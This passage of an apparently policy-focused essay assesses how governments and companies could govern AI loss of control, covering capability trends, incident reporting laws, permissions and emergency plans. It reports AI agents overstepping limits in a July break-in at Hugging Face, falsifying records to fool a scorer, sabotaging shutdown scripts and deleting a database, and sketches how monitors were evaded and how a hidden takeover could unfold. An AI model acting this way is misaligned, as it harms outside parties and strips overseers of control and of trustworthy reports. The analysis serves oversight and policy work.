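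How much the two causes compete also depends on the policy. A halt to AI development would sacrifice much of what Castro has in mind, and its supporters should have to justify that. A regulator with enough staff and the power to demand records would be useful against both an escaped agent and a discriminatory lending system, neither of which Bode's broken regulators could deal with. The argument is about priorities, so even if it is right, it gives no reason to think that loss of control is unlikely.

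### Who gains from the warnings

Thickstun remarked that investors hear stories of dangerous models as stories of powerful ones. A stronger criticism is that the companies want regulation as well as money. Andrew Ng, who founded the Google Brain research project, said in September that talk of extinction is closer to science fiction than to science, and that the industry stirs it up to get attention and influence policy. According to Science and Technology Daily, he has long worried about large companies using fear to obtain rules that keep newcomers out. The computer scientist Yann LeCun mocked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for calling GPT-2 too dangerous in 2019. Dong observes that each company tends to stress the risks its own research is best placed to solve.

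Zheng finds it very odd that the companies issuing the warnings keep racing to build more powerful models. He does not think this proves they are manufacturing a panic, though he won't rule out that they use safety talk to strengthen their position.

A motive to exaggerate is a reason to check a claim, and in July people outside OpenAI could check. Hugging Face had found the intruders in its own systems before OpenAI came forward. Exaggerating the danger would also be a poor way to impress investors, because it could force OpenAI to stop development. The company's published safety policy commits it to stop developing any model whose hacking ability reaches a level it calls "critical" until suitable safeguards exist, and Platformer reports that safety experts thought the July models had reached that level.

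The sceptics have interests too, but so does nearly everyone in this debate, so an interest alone is not a reason to dismiss a speaker. Jensen Huang, who calls the choice between safety and speed a false one and opposes new regulation, runs Nvidia, which sells chips to AI developers. Brookings discloses that Meta is a donor but says donors do not influence its findings. Archer works at Microsoft. On the other side, Platformer's columnist is engaged to someone who works at Anthropic.

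The incentive objection is much more persuasive about who should write the rules than about whether the warnings are false. Stoller (2026), in *Under Cover Of AI Doomsday, Big Tech Is Writing Its Own Rules*, argues that the more immediate danger is letting the people who build AI decide how they are governed. That could be true even if their warnings are correct. It is a good reason to distrust a bill drafted by an AI company, but it doesn't support leaving the companies alone, because then they would be deciding for themselves.

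## The case for governing loss of control before it happens

Regulators usually learn from accidents. After a plane crash, investigators work out what failed, and regulators change the rules for other aircraft. The argument for governing loss of control early begins with the possibility that the worst case would leave no one to investigate it, or no one with the power to act on the findings.

In their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky argue that researchers can practise their methods only on AI systems too weak to overpower people. They argue that those methods must nonetheless work on the first system strong enough to do so, because nobody would get a second try after a failure.

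This is a sound reason not to wait for the worst case, but it doesn't show how likely that case is. People can still learn from smaller AI incidents, provided that somebody investigates them and draws the lessons in time. Governments have learned a good deal from false alarms about how to prevent a full nuclear war, though nobody has ever fought one.

Some smaller steps, such as releasing a model's weights, are also hard to undo. Nobody can recall a model once thousands of people have copied it. Defense One's *July’s breakout at OpenAI was far more complex than initially realized* notes that the big AI companies are generally only a few months ahead of open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, wrote in August that companies can restrict the models they run themselves, but that it is harder to impose such limits in advance on everyone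 who uses an open model. He added that open models had not yet shown any tendency to deceive people. Even someone who thinks extinction is fanciful therefore has reason to want rules about releasing weights in place before the weights are released.

### The lead-time sum

Early action matters more if AI systems change faster than laws do. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and defines a model's time horizon as the length of task it completes half the time. The longest time horizon was about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that by November 2026 the best public models reached up to 27 hours, and the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months.

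Suppose a law takes 24 months from first draft to taking effect:

24 ÷ 3.6 ≈ 6.7 doublings, and 2^6.7 ≈ 100

If the best models can manage 27 hours of skilled work when drafting begins, their successors will manage about 2,700 hours, well over a year of full-time work, when the law takes effect.

Some laws take much longer than others to come into force. California's SB 53 took about 12 months from its introduction to taking effect. The EU's AI Act took about 40 months from the European Commission's proposal to its entry into force, and many of its duties started later. The pace of AI progress could also change. According to *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), the length of tasks that AI systems can complete doubled roughly every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

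| Time to make the law | Growth if horizons double every 3.6 months | Growth if they double every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 10-fold | 3-fold |
| 24 months | 100-fold | 11-fold |
| 40 months | 2,200-fold | 50-fold |

The measured pace holds up fairly well under recalculation. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people, and the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent. A 10 per cent error would put growth over 24 months between 67-fold and 170-fold. The horizons are less certain, since a systematic error in the human times could move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. That would change the starting point but not the hundredfold growth.

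A bigger assumption is that the trend will continue for two years, into task lengths that nobody has tested. In March, METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) counted only about 230 tasks in the set then in use, none longer than 30 hours, and identified task choice as the most important source of uncertainty. Equal multiples of length may also not be equally hard. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results from 26 AI systems and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Some of the past growth was therefore easier than it looked. Above 30 minutes, the relationship between length and difficulty was fairly regular, which mildly supports extrapolating the trend.

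The most serious doubt is whether METR's tasks resemble real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the trend with data from inside OpenAI and Google, using a stricter standard of 80 per cent success. Naam's reconstruction of the trend puts the time horizon at 26.7 hours at the start of September. OpenAI's data give about 12 minutes, which is 133 times shorter, and Google's give about 9 minutes. Some of the real tasks may have been impossible, an objection Naam discusses. But real work looks harder than the benchmark even by the looser standard. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents complete 46 per cent of research tasks of two to four hours without help. Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations predicted. If that continues, the calculation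 overstates how much will change while legislators work.

There is also evidence that the sum is too cautious. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI is speeding up AI development. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as before October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own research work probably explained most of the increase. If AI keeps speeding up its own development, capabilities will grow faster than a constant doubling time implies. Outsiders can't check METR's estimate properly, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

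With this much uncertainty in both directions, the calculation is more useful for deciding how to write a law than for predicting what AI will do in 2028. A law that lists the abilities of current models will probably be out of date when it takes effect, even if growth is only threefold. A law that requires developers to keep records and admit inspectors should last longer. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) supports the same conclusion without relying on a trend line. It sets March 2028 as the target for an automated AI researcher, and a law begun in December 2026 that took two years to come into effect would arrive nine months after that.

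Companies can move much faster than legislatures. By September, OpenAI could halt a straying agent the same day. But it made that improvement after its agents had attacked another company, and the next developer may not do the same until it has a similar incident.

### Why longer tasks don't by themselves mean lost control

A time horizon measures how hard a task a model can finish, not how long it runs without supervision or whether it stops when told to. An AI system that could do a year's work would still be under control if people could reliably redirect it and switch it off. But Replit's agent disobeyed a clear instruction during a fairly modest job.

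Models' ability to complete longer tasks affects the risk of loss of control indirectly. A model would need that ability to keep a hidden operation going inside a company, and a manager with one afternoon to review a year of its work will miss things. Forecasting a loss of control also requires knowing what models tend to do and whether anyone would catch them.

METR looked for that evidence in its first Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026. METR had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and to private information about how the companies used them. The main danger it considered was a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission.

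METR's *Progress Report March* (2026) summarises how the agents performed on six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges, one of which was to hack METR's own infrastructure. When progress was easy to check, the agents completed software projects that would take experts days or weeks. They were much weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating an opponent.

METR also collected incidents from public reports, companies' private disclosures and its own tests. It rated each one by how far the agent had knowingly exceeded its limits and how much it had done to avoid detection. Agents given hard tasks routinely overstepped their limits or deceived people to finish, or to appear to have finished. But outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious action to gain long-term power.

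To test Anthropic's safeguards, a METR researcher spent weeks inside the company playing the part of a misbehaving model, and disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. The monitors would have caught the attempt almost immediately if they had also been reading the researcher's notes. The models METR studied had to write out their reasoning to do hard tasks, which gives monitors the equivalent of those notes. METR therefore thought current models would find it very hard to defeat the monitors.

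METR concluded that agents at these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small rogue deployment, but could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept one going against a high-priority effort to shut it down. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

The July break-in was a partial test of this. The agents were not a rogue deployment in METR's sense, because OpenAI had started all of them, but they did run a large unauthorised project for nearly 12 days. OpenAI stopped them within a few days of making it a priority. Both facts fit METR's conclusion. The reassurance about monitors held up less well, because OpenAI was not reading the agents' chain of thought in those evaluations. If monitoring works when a company uses it, there is a good argument for requiring companies to use it.

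### The state of vulnerability

Stix and colleagues expect a future "state of vulnerability" even if researchers learn to align AI systems perfectly. In that state, AI systems have enough ability, access and permission to cause a loss of control, or could get them unaided, and only a trigger is missing. The degree of vulnerability determines how far the harm will spread once a trigger occurs.

Stix and colleagues think society will probably reach a state in which misalignment or a pure malfunction could trigger loss of control, unless it manages two pressures carefully. AI systems are becoming more capable, and companies and governments have growing reasons to use them in important places with fewer restrictions. A malfunctioning agent that manages a power grid, for example, might misinterpret a fault and black out a region while trying to do exactly what its operators wanted. Solving alignment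 would not prevent this, because nobody can guarantee in advance that a complicated system will never malfunction. Stix and colleagues conclude that people would have to hold the danger in "perennial suspension" by limiting what AI systems may do, monitoring them constantly and planning for emergencies.

Stix and colleagues call it highly unlikely that society would never encounter a loss-of-control threat. That conclusion depends largely on the word "never", because a constant risk of 1 per cent a year adds up to about 40 per cent over 50 years and near certainty over 500. Even if the claim is true, a government can infer very little from it about the next five years. They don't estimate the likelihood of any particular scenario. The yearly risk might also fall as safeguards improve, as it has in aviation. A malfunctioning system that isn't resisting anyone should usually be easier to stop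 than a misaligned one, so pure malfunctions seem more likely to cause bounded losses of control than strict ones.

The idea is still useful because it focuses on something people can measure. A hospital can't easily determine whether its AI agent is aligned, but it can count the systems the agent can change.

### July as a warning shot

Ajeya Cotra, who helped lead METR's investigation, thinks the July break-in was a major warning and possibly the last clear one. Defense One quotes Cotra as saying, "Another jump like this could put us in very dangerous territory."

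Cotra judged that the events of July were more than half the distance from earlier cases of reward hacking to an AI takeover. Six months before the break-in, a typical publicly known case involved a single agent that edited a test or opened an answer file. In July, more than 1,000 agents worked together on projects that outlasted individual agents. They had more ambitious aims and made more effort to cover their tracks.

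The takeover Cotra describes would begin inside an AI company. Agents would keep a hidden operation running there, weaken the systems meant to detect it and recruit newer models as the company developed them. As the company handed more of its work to AI, the operation would gain influence over how later models turned out. By then, governments and armed forces might depend on the same models. In late August, Cotra thought leading agents would probably be capable of the first step within six months, but gave no date for the rest.

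Nobody has a scale for checking the claim about more than half the distance, and the path has many steps. If there were five steps, each with a 70 per cent chance of following from the last, the chance of completing all five would be about 17 per cent. These numbers are only illustrative, and success at one step could make the next much easier. Still, anyone who takes "six months" to mean a takeover within six months has misunderstood the forecast.

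Cotra has a more persuasive reason for thinking that later warnings may be less clear. The July agents were mainly trying to fool an automatic scorer. Agents that tried as hard to fool people might leave less evidence, and a company might also keep quiet about what it found. Kapoor and Narayanan instead expect problems to keep becoming public while the harm is small. The July incident did end that way, but OpenAI was slow to notice it, which supports Cotra.

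In January 2026 Cotra guessed that the longest time horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. By March that seemed much too conservative, because METR had estimated 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, though with a range from 5.3 to 66. In November METR reported 27 hours, close to the original guess. METR had moved to a newer and harder set of tasks by then, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. They are still a reason for some caution about revising a forecast after one surprising result.

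### Three different proposals

People who agree that governments should act early disagree about what governments should do. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, thinks much of the danger comes from building AI systems that pursue goals. In 2025, he and his colleagues proposed a "Scientist AI" that would explain and predict without having goals of its own, and could check the actions that AI agents propose. That October, he also signed a public statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it will be safe and controllable and the public strongly supports building it. These proposals would leave most present uses of AI alone. A weakness of the Scientist AI proposal is that other developers could keep building agents, and someone could connect even a system without goals to software that acts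 on its answers.

Soares wants governments to stop the race to superintelligence now, through an international agreement that limits and monitors the computing power needed for it. The proposal rests on the belief that nobody will get a second try, so a way to stop that only becomes available later may come too late. It is the most expensive proposal and the hardest to enforce, because countries that distrust one another would have to verify that none of them was cheating.

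The "Pacing the Frontier" letter of 28 July asks the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that ever becomes necessary (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). Someone could sign it while opposing any slowdown today. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) counted 1,134 signatories on the first day, all working at companies that build the most advanced models. They included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

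Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) suggests in its title why people might ask a government to help slow down their own employers. In a prisoner's dilemma, both sides would be better off if both held back, but each does better by going ahead, whatever the other does. An AI company that slows down alone loses customers and staff to its rivals, so it might welcome a rule that binds all of them. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said after the break-in that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" to give society time to strengthen its defences.

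OpenAI endorsed the letter's aim, saying that the world may need to slow AI development at some point. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Mowshowitz argues for starting early because companies, and eventually governments, can't improvise this kind of cooperation in a crisis. Without preparation, they might fail to coordinate or have to use much worse methods. This is a good argument for building the tools, but it leaves open who would decide to use them and on what evidence. Bengio, Soares and many of the signatories would probably disagree on those questions.

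### Preparations that are worth making anyway

Some measures would be useful even if no AI system ever escaped control. Stix and colleagues concentrate on what an organisation can decide for itself: where it uses an AI system, what the system can reach and what it may do. They recommend asking whether a failure could spread to connected systems and whether the task requires each kind of access.

Suppose a clinic uses an agent to summarise patients' records. The agent needs to read the records, but not to delete them or send email. Removing those two permissions might take a technician an afternoon, and it would protect patients from a misaligned agent. It would also protect them from an agent that misread its instructions, a safeguard Replit's customer could have used, and from a criminal who hijacked the agent, as attackers did with one of Binance's AI tools. Emergency planning for loss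 of control would also be useful more widely, since many of the same people would respond to an ordinary cyberattack.

Even easy precautions have drawbacks, and developers can put usability first, as Anthropic did when it chose which version of Mythos 5 to release. Limiting agents' access also reduces what they can do for a company. Stix and colleagues expect this commercial pressure to push organisations towards the state of vulnerability, and it is the main reason voluntary precautions may not be enough. A rule that applied to every developer would at least keep careful developers from losing business to competitors that take fewer precautions.

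Other precautions can backfire, as the limits on American models' hacking abilities did when Hugging Face was trying to defend itself. Regulators should check how a measure would affect people trying to stop an attack before calling it harmless.

### False alarms

Stix and colleagues worry that if people "cry wolf" over minor failures, others will come to see loss of control as remote and speculative.

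This is a strong objection to dramatic predictions and to emergency measures that rest on them. It also gives forecasters a reason to be specific. A vaguer warning would have been safer for Cotra's reputation, but less useful to everyone else. Cotra's six months end in late February 2027, and if nothing by then suggests that agents could sustain a hidden operation inside an AI company, people should trust the next such forecast less.

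The objection is much weaker against routine precautions. A company can tighten an agent's permissions without telling anyone that disaster is near, so nobody loses credibility if the agent then behaves well. Ignoring an alarm also has bad consequences, as OpenAI learned last summer.

### Whether small incidents predict large ones

In industry, the number of minor accidents can be a poor guide to the risk of a major one. Before an explosion killed 15 people at BP's Texas City refinery in 2005, the company had taken its low rate of personal injuries as a sign that the plant was safe, but slips and falls have different causes from explosions.

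Investigators might learn nothing about whether an AI agent would resist a shutdown from a thousand cases of agents misreading instructions. Small incidents are evidence about large ones only when they share causes, so investigators need to compare causes rather than count incidents.

The July break-in had several features of the disasters people fear, including agents that knowingly went beyond their limits and staff who let the run continue after an alert. However, the agents didn't fight the shutdown, and there is no sign that they could have survived outside OpenAI's computers. The break-in is therefore decent evidence that monitoring and containment can fail together, but much weaker evidence that an AI system would try to keep control from people permanently.

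### Tiny chances of vast harm

Philosophers use the term "Pascal's mugging" for an argument in which an enormous stake overwhelms a tiny probability. In one version, a stranger demands your wallet and promises a fantastic reward tomorrow. However little you trust him, he can increase the promise until handing over the wallet seems worthwhile. Similarly, a one-in-a-billion chance of killing all 8 billion people amounts to 8 expected deaths, and anyone who counts the unborn can make the number as large as they like. That reasoning could justify almost any restriction on AI, but it could also justify having none, because there is a tiny chance that a restriction would delay a cure that saves humanity.

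Many people who worry about AI, including Evan Hubinger, reply that they don't think the chance is tiny. But their estimates are personal judgements, which a sceptic need not accept.

A better reply is to ask how likely a disaster would have to be for a particular measure to pay for itself. Suppose a government spends $100 million a year on inspecting AI developers. The least costly of the concrete loss-of-control scenarios that Stix and colleagues examined would cost about $30 billion. If inspections were certain to prevent it, they would break even at a risk of 1 in 300 a year. If they had only a 1 in 10 chance of preventing it, the risk would have to be 1 in 30. People can reasonably dispute whether the risk is that high, but the calculation doesn't rely on a tiny probability or on human extinction. It also leaves out the benefit of preventing any smaller incidents.

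A $30 billion disaster could never justify a halt to advanced AI development that cost $1 trillion a year, so supporters of a halt have to rely on far larger losses, such as extinction. Stix and colleagues value the loss from extinction at $550 trillion. At that figure, the halt would break even if it completely removed a risk of about 1 in 550 a year. Nobody has the evidence to tell 1 in 550 from 1 in 50 or 1 in 50,000 for something that has never happened. The objection about tiny probabilities is therefore serious against Soares's proposal, but fairly weak against inspections, permissions and monitoring.

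## Warning signs, reporting duties and emergency plans

During the Cold War, American intelligence analysts listed the steps an enemy would probably take before an attack, such as moving troops or preparing missiles, and watched for them. They called each step an indicator, and evidence that it was happening an indication. In February 2026 the Institute for Security and Technology applied this method to loss of control and proposed seven indicators, which companies can start watching for without waiting for a new law.

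### Seven indicators

| Indicator | Behaviour | What would count as an observation |
|---|---|---|
| Scheming | Secretly pursuing a different goal while appearing to behave well | Written reasoning that is missing, inconsistent or made up afterwards |
| Manipulation | Exploiting susceptible people or weakly supervised settings | An agent adapts its approach to its target, or enlists other AI systems to gain access |
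| Deception | Creating false beliefs by misstatement or omission | Answers that differ between tests and real use, or that mislead some kinds of user |
| Self-preservation | Avoiding shutdown, correction or replacement | An agent hides errors, resists being switched off or returns to old behaviour after a safety update |
| Unauthorised resource acquisition | Getting access, tools or data beyond its limits | Unexpected network connections, unusual requests for permission or attempts to take data out |
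| Goal misgeneralisation | Competently pursuing a goal it learned by mistake | Success in training but failure in new settings, or a target met by a harmful route |
| Model and behaviour drift | Gradually behaving worse after release | Changes to a model that nobody logged, or a slow decline in truthfulness |

Goal misgeneralisation is probably the least familiar of these. A chatbot trained to earn high satisfaction ratings may learn to agree with its users. Agreeing earns high ratings in training, but in real use it leaves dangerous misconceptions uncorrected.

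Unauthorised resource acquisition is much easier to detect than scheming. It leaves traces in network logs, and a company can look for them without knowing anything about a model's goals. OpenAI's monitoring had picked up signs of it by 27 June, two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. A model that schemes well, by contrast, appears to behave well. Gaps in its written reasoning are weak evidence of scheming, since chain of thought is an incomplete record anyway.

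Some of the Institute's examples are stronger evidence than others. It classifies the deletion of a database by Replit's agent as deception, self-preservation and scheming, partly because the agent created over 4,000 fake user records and said that nobody could restore the data. But the statement about restoring the data may have been a mistake rather than deception. Experiments by Palisade Research, which the Institute also describes, are better evidence because they tested resistance to shutdown directly. In the initial trials, OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown script in 79 of 100 runs. Clearer instructions that shutdown took priority reduced the sabotage, but some models still sabotaged the script.

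The Institute also proposes warning levels from 0 to 5. At level 1, the indicators appear only in research and controlled tests. Level 2 adds isolated incidents in real use, and level 3 covers consistent patterns across different uses, or two indicators in the same system. Level 4 involves widespread incidents, three or more indicators in one case, strategic concealment and measurable harm. In February, it took no position on which level applied.

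The July break-in fits this scale badly. It began in an evaluation, which suggests level 1, but it reached another company's live systems. It also combined acquiring resources without authorisation, deceiving an automated scorer and trying to meet a target by a harmful route, which suggests level 4. Level 3 probably best describes late 2026, since models from several developers have behaved in similar ways but serious incidents in everyday products are still uncommon. The scale would work better if its levels depended on whose systems an agent had reached, not on whether the developer was running a test.

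Verma, one of the Institute's authors, argued in December that companies had quickly locked down their systems after the summer's escapes but had not improved their ability to detect a loss of control as quickly. The record mostly supports this. Anthropic took about seven months to notice its January incident. OpenAI's 12-minute alert in September shows that detection can be fast, but that agent had made an unexpected network connection. Mythos 5's reasoning made its actions look harmless to one of Anthropic's monitors, and that kind of behavior is harder to notice.

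### Reporting duties

A warning inside one company helps other people only if the company passes it on. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, requires developers of frontier models to report four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- Somebody gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, or changes or copies them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
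- A catastrophic risk comes about and causes harm. The law defines such a risk as one that a single incident will kill or seriously injure over 50 people, or do over $1 billion of damage to property.
- Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk. Evaluations designed to elicit such deception do not count.

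The list is wider than press reports suggested, since they mentioned only the threshold for catastrophes. It also treats stolen weights and loss of control as separate events, which makes sense because a thief who copies a model has exploited an ordinary security failure, and the developer may still have full control of the original. A model that copied its own weights to an outside computer could count as both.

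But both headings require somebody to be hurt. Read literally, the law would not require a developer to report that spies had stolen its most capable model until the theft led to an injury or a catastrophe. The law also does not define "loss of control". It applies only to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, although it encourages developers to report incidents with smaller models.

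New York's RAISE Act uses the same four triggers, according to an encyclopaedia article on the *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. The law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) gives the start date as 1 January 2027, so the act was not in force in July. Davis Polk, another law firm, notes that the New York office receiving the reports may accept federal incident-reporting standards in place of the state's own. Illinois has also passed a frontier AI law that includes incident reporting. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) supports this approach because AI changes faster than detailed rules can.

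The EU's AI Act requires companies to report "serious incidents" involving the most capable general-purpose models. The term covers deaths and serious harm to health, as well as serious harm to property and serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* points out that the law is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be. The EU's voluntary code of practice adds deadlines. It gives companies five days to file an initial report on a serious cybersecurity breach, and mentions cyberattacks and the copying of model weights, including by the model itself.

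| Rules | Status | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Binding | 15 days from discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The state's Office of Emergency Services, or a suitable authority such as the police for imminent risks |
| New York's RAISE Act | Binding from January 2027 | 72 hours, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | An office in the state's Department of Financial Services |
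| EU AI Act | Binding | "Without undue delay" | The EU's AI Office |
| EU code of practice | Voluntary to sign | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | The EU's AI Office |

Fisher Phillips, a law firm that advises employers, says New York's 72-hour reporting deadline runs from when the developer determines that an incident has occurred. California's 15-day deadline runs from when the incident is discovered. Under either law, a company that takes a long time to detect an incident can still meet the deadline.

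### The July break-in, trigger by trigger

| Trigger | What happened in July | Was a report due? |
|---|---|---|
| California: access to weights | Nobody has reported an injury | No |
| California: catastrophic harm | Agents carried out an unsupervised cyberattack, but the known damage was far below the threshold | No |
| California: loss of control | Nobody has reported a death or injury | No |
| California: deceiving the developer | Agents falsified records, mainly to fool an automated scorer | Arguable, but the state said no |
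| New York: all four triggers | The law was not in force | No |
| EU AI Act: serious incident | Agents broke into an outside company's systems | Disputed |
| EU code: serious cybersecurity breach | Agents using a signatory's models carried out a cyberattack | Probably, if the EU rules covered the models |

California's trigger for deception comes closest to applying, because it doesn't require an injury. The July evaluation tested hacking, so the exemption for tests designed to elicit deception probably would not apply. Agents had falsified records and written about getting past automated security checks, but OpenAI could argue that fooling a scorer is not the same as subverting the company's monitoring. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state concluded the break-in did not meet the reporting threshold.

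OpenAI disclosed the break-in publicly, though no California law required it to (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). There is no public sign that it also reported the break-in to the Office of Emergency Services. It could have done so without outsiders knowing, because SB 53 exempts these reports from the state's public records law.

In Europe, OpenAI filed a serious incident report, apparently about this break-in. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, doubts that the law required one. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues that the incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. One difficulty is that the AI Act's duties fall on companies that put models on the European market, and most of the agents in the attack ran an unreleased model. A few ran the public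 GPT-5.6 Sol, and without them the case for a duty to report would have been weaker.

Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, reports that the AI Office found OpenAI's and Anthropic's voluntary disclosures insufficient and formally requested more information. The Office has had enforcement powers since August. Euractiv reports that OpenAI filed no formal report on a separate incident, known as RubyGems, though the Office knew of it and was in contact with the company.

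If a reporting duty had clearly applied, OpenAI would have had little trouble meeting the deadlines. Its responders connected their agents to Hugging Face on 20 July, and the company disclosed the incident publicly on 21 July. Counting from 20 July, New York's rule would have required a report by 23 July, the EU code by 25 July and California by 4 August.

Reporting the earlier intrusion could have been more useful. On 5 July OpenAI's responders discovered that agents had gained administrator access to an internal service. A 72-hour reporting deadline would have fallen on 8 July, three days before agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. An official who received the report might have asked whether it was safe to resume the evaluation. No law in the table clearly required such a report, because the intrusion had not yet hurt anyone or damaged anything outside OpenAI.

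OpenAI has asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation. Developers would have to monitor these models for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. This would cover the attack on Hugging Face and most of Anthropic's incidents. It might miss the British case, in which Mythos 5 tried to trick a maintainer into accepting malicious code, and it seems to leave out the intrusion of 5 July, because that affected only OpenAI. OpenAI also wants stronger protections against models that get around a developer's internal controls, but a duty to protect a system doesn't oblige the developer to report when the protection fails. A better reporting rule would include any case in which an agent gains unauthorised administrator access, whoever owns the system.

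California has acted without new legislation. In September Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new safety rules, reviving parts of a bill he vetoed two years earlier (CalMatters, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026). The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, subpoenaed OpenAI and then sued it in November. He calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because of the company's poor security practices (Huo, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, 2026). So an incident can lead to a lawsuit even if no reporting duty applied to it, and whether or not anyone calls it a loss of control.

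### Limiting what an AI system can do

Researchers don't yet know which abilities and tendencies in a model lead to loss of control. Stix and colleagues therefore designed their three-part preventive framework around the conditions in which an organisation uses the model.

An AI system's deployment context is its task and the environment it works in. An organisation should first decide whether the context is high-stakes, as it would be in critical infrastructure, the military or AI research. It should then work out how a failure could spread to connected systems, including ones that don't use AI, and have people try to cause such failures in tests.

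Affordances are the resources and opportunities that let a system affect the world, such as an internet connection or an email account. For each one, the organisation should ask whether the task needs it and list everything the system could do with it, including actions nobody wants.

Permissions are what the organisation authorises a system to do with its affordances, such as reading patients' records but not deleting them. Stix and colleagues recommend least privilege, the old security principle of granting only the permissions a task requires. They also warn that more capable systems may persuade poorly informed users to grant extra affordances or permissions, so a user's approval should not always be enough.

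OpenAI's July evaluation would have done badly on all three parts. The context was high-stakes because the evaluation involved AI research and deliberately tested hacking. A list of everything agents could do with the internal software service should have included leaving notes for one another and reaching the internet. The shared login gave many agents the same permissions, whatever their tasks required.

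The framework also covers cases in which no barrier fails. Bhushan describes the problem in the British test as agents being able to do more than they were meant to. They needed internet access to download tools, but they didn't need permission to create accounts or contact strangers. Software that allowed downloads only from a short list of sites would have enforced that limit.

These limits protect against both kinds of failure, but only if people anticipate how a system might use what it has. A team that had never seen agents use a software service as a message board might have left that use off its list. The framework therefore needs updating after each incident, which depends on companies sharing what they learn.

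### Emergency plans

RAND's 2025 report on loss-of-control emergencies divides preparation into detecting a problem, escalating it to people who can act, and containing and mitigating the damage. It proposes that governments and developers agree on warning signs and lines of communication before an emergency, but no company has to follow its proposals.

By this division, OpenAI's main failure on 27 June was in escalation. Staff had detected the agents' activity but let the run continue, so better monitoring alone would not have fixed the problem.

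A company that uses agents could write a basic plan in a few pages. The plan should name someone on duty who can stop an agent at any hour without asking a manager whose project would suffer. It should explain how to cut off the agent's accounts and network access without the agent's cooperation, and list the passwords to replace afterwards. Staff also need a communication channel the agent can't read. They should then rehearse the plan, preferably by switching off an agent that is doing real work, because the company may discover that other systems depend on it.

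Governments also need to practise responding to a loss-of-control incident. The Institute for Security and Technology ran two exercises that included elements of one, and found that policymakers understood much less about the possible consequences than researchers did. Ordinary cyber emergency teams already know how to isolate machines and restore data, but they would also need help from the model's developer, who may be the only one able to shut down every copy of the model or say how it is likely to react. If anyone can download the model, responders would have to concentrate on the machines it is using.

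### Finding the cause

After an emergency, the people who ended it may want to delete everything connected with it, which would destroy the evidence about why the model acted as it did. In July METR proposed that AI companies keep systematic records of incidents and investigate the worst in depth, with independent researchers leading or at least reviewing the investigations. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR had already documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions.

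METR wants each investigation to establish which models took part, which safeguards were active, how the agents' reasoning developed, whether they deceived people or worked together, and whether they would have done something worse in other circumstances. Investigators would then look for the cause, asking whether particular training runs had rewarded the behaviour and whether the developer's planned remedy would address that.

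A full investigation requires much more access than outsiders usually get. METR asks that investigators be able to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. In the most thorough inquiries, investigators would also remove parts of the training data and retrain the model to see whether the behaviour disappeared. This could take weeks or months, so METR suggests first publishing basic facts from a narrower inquiry.

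METR did not have all of this access in its own August inquiry and could not, for example, run the main model. A developer could keep a sealed copy of any model involved in a serious incident and let approved investigators run it on machines with no outside connection. Keeping a dangerous model carries some risk, but OpenAI kept encrypted weights anyway, so the extra risk would come mainly from running it.

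METR's proposal is mainly useful against loss of control, because it is the only measure discussed here that could show why a model tried to break in.

### National plans and pending laws

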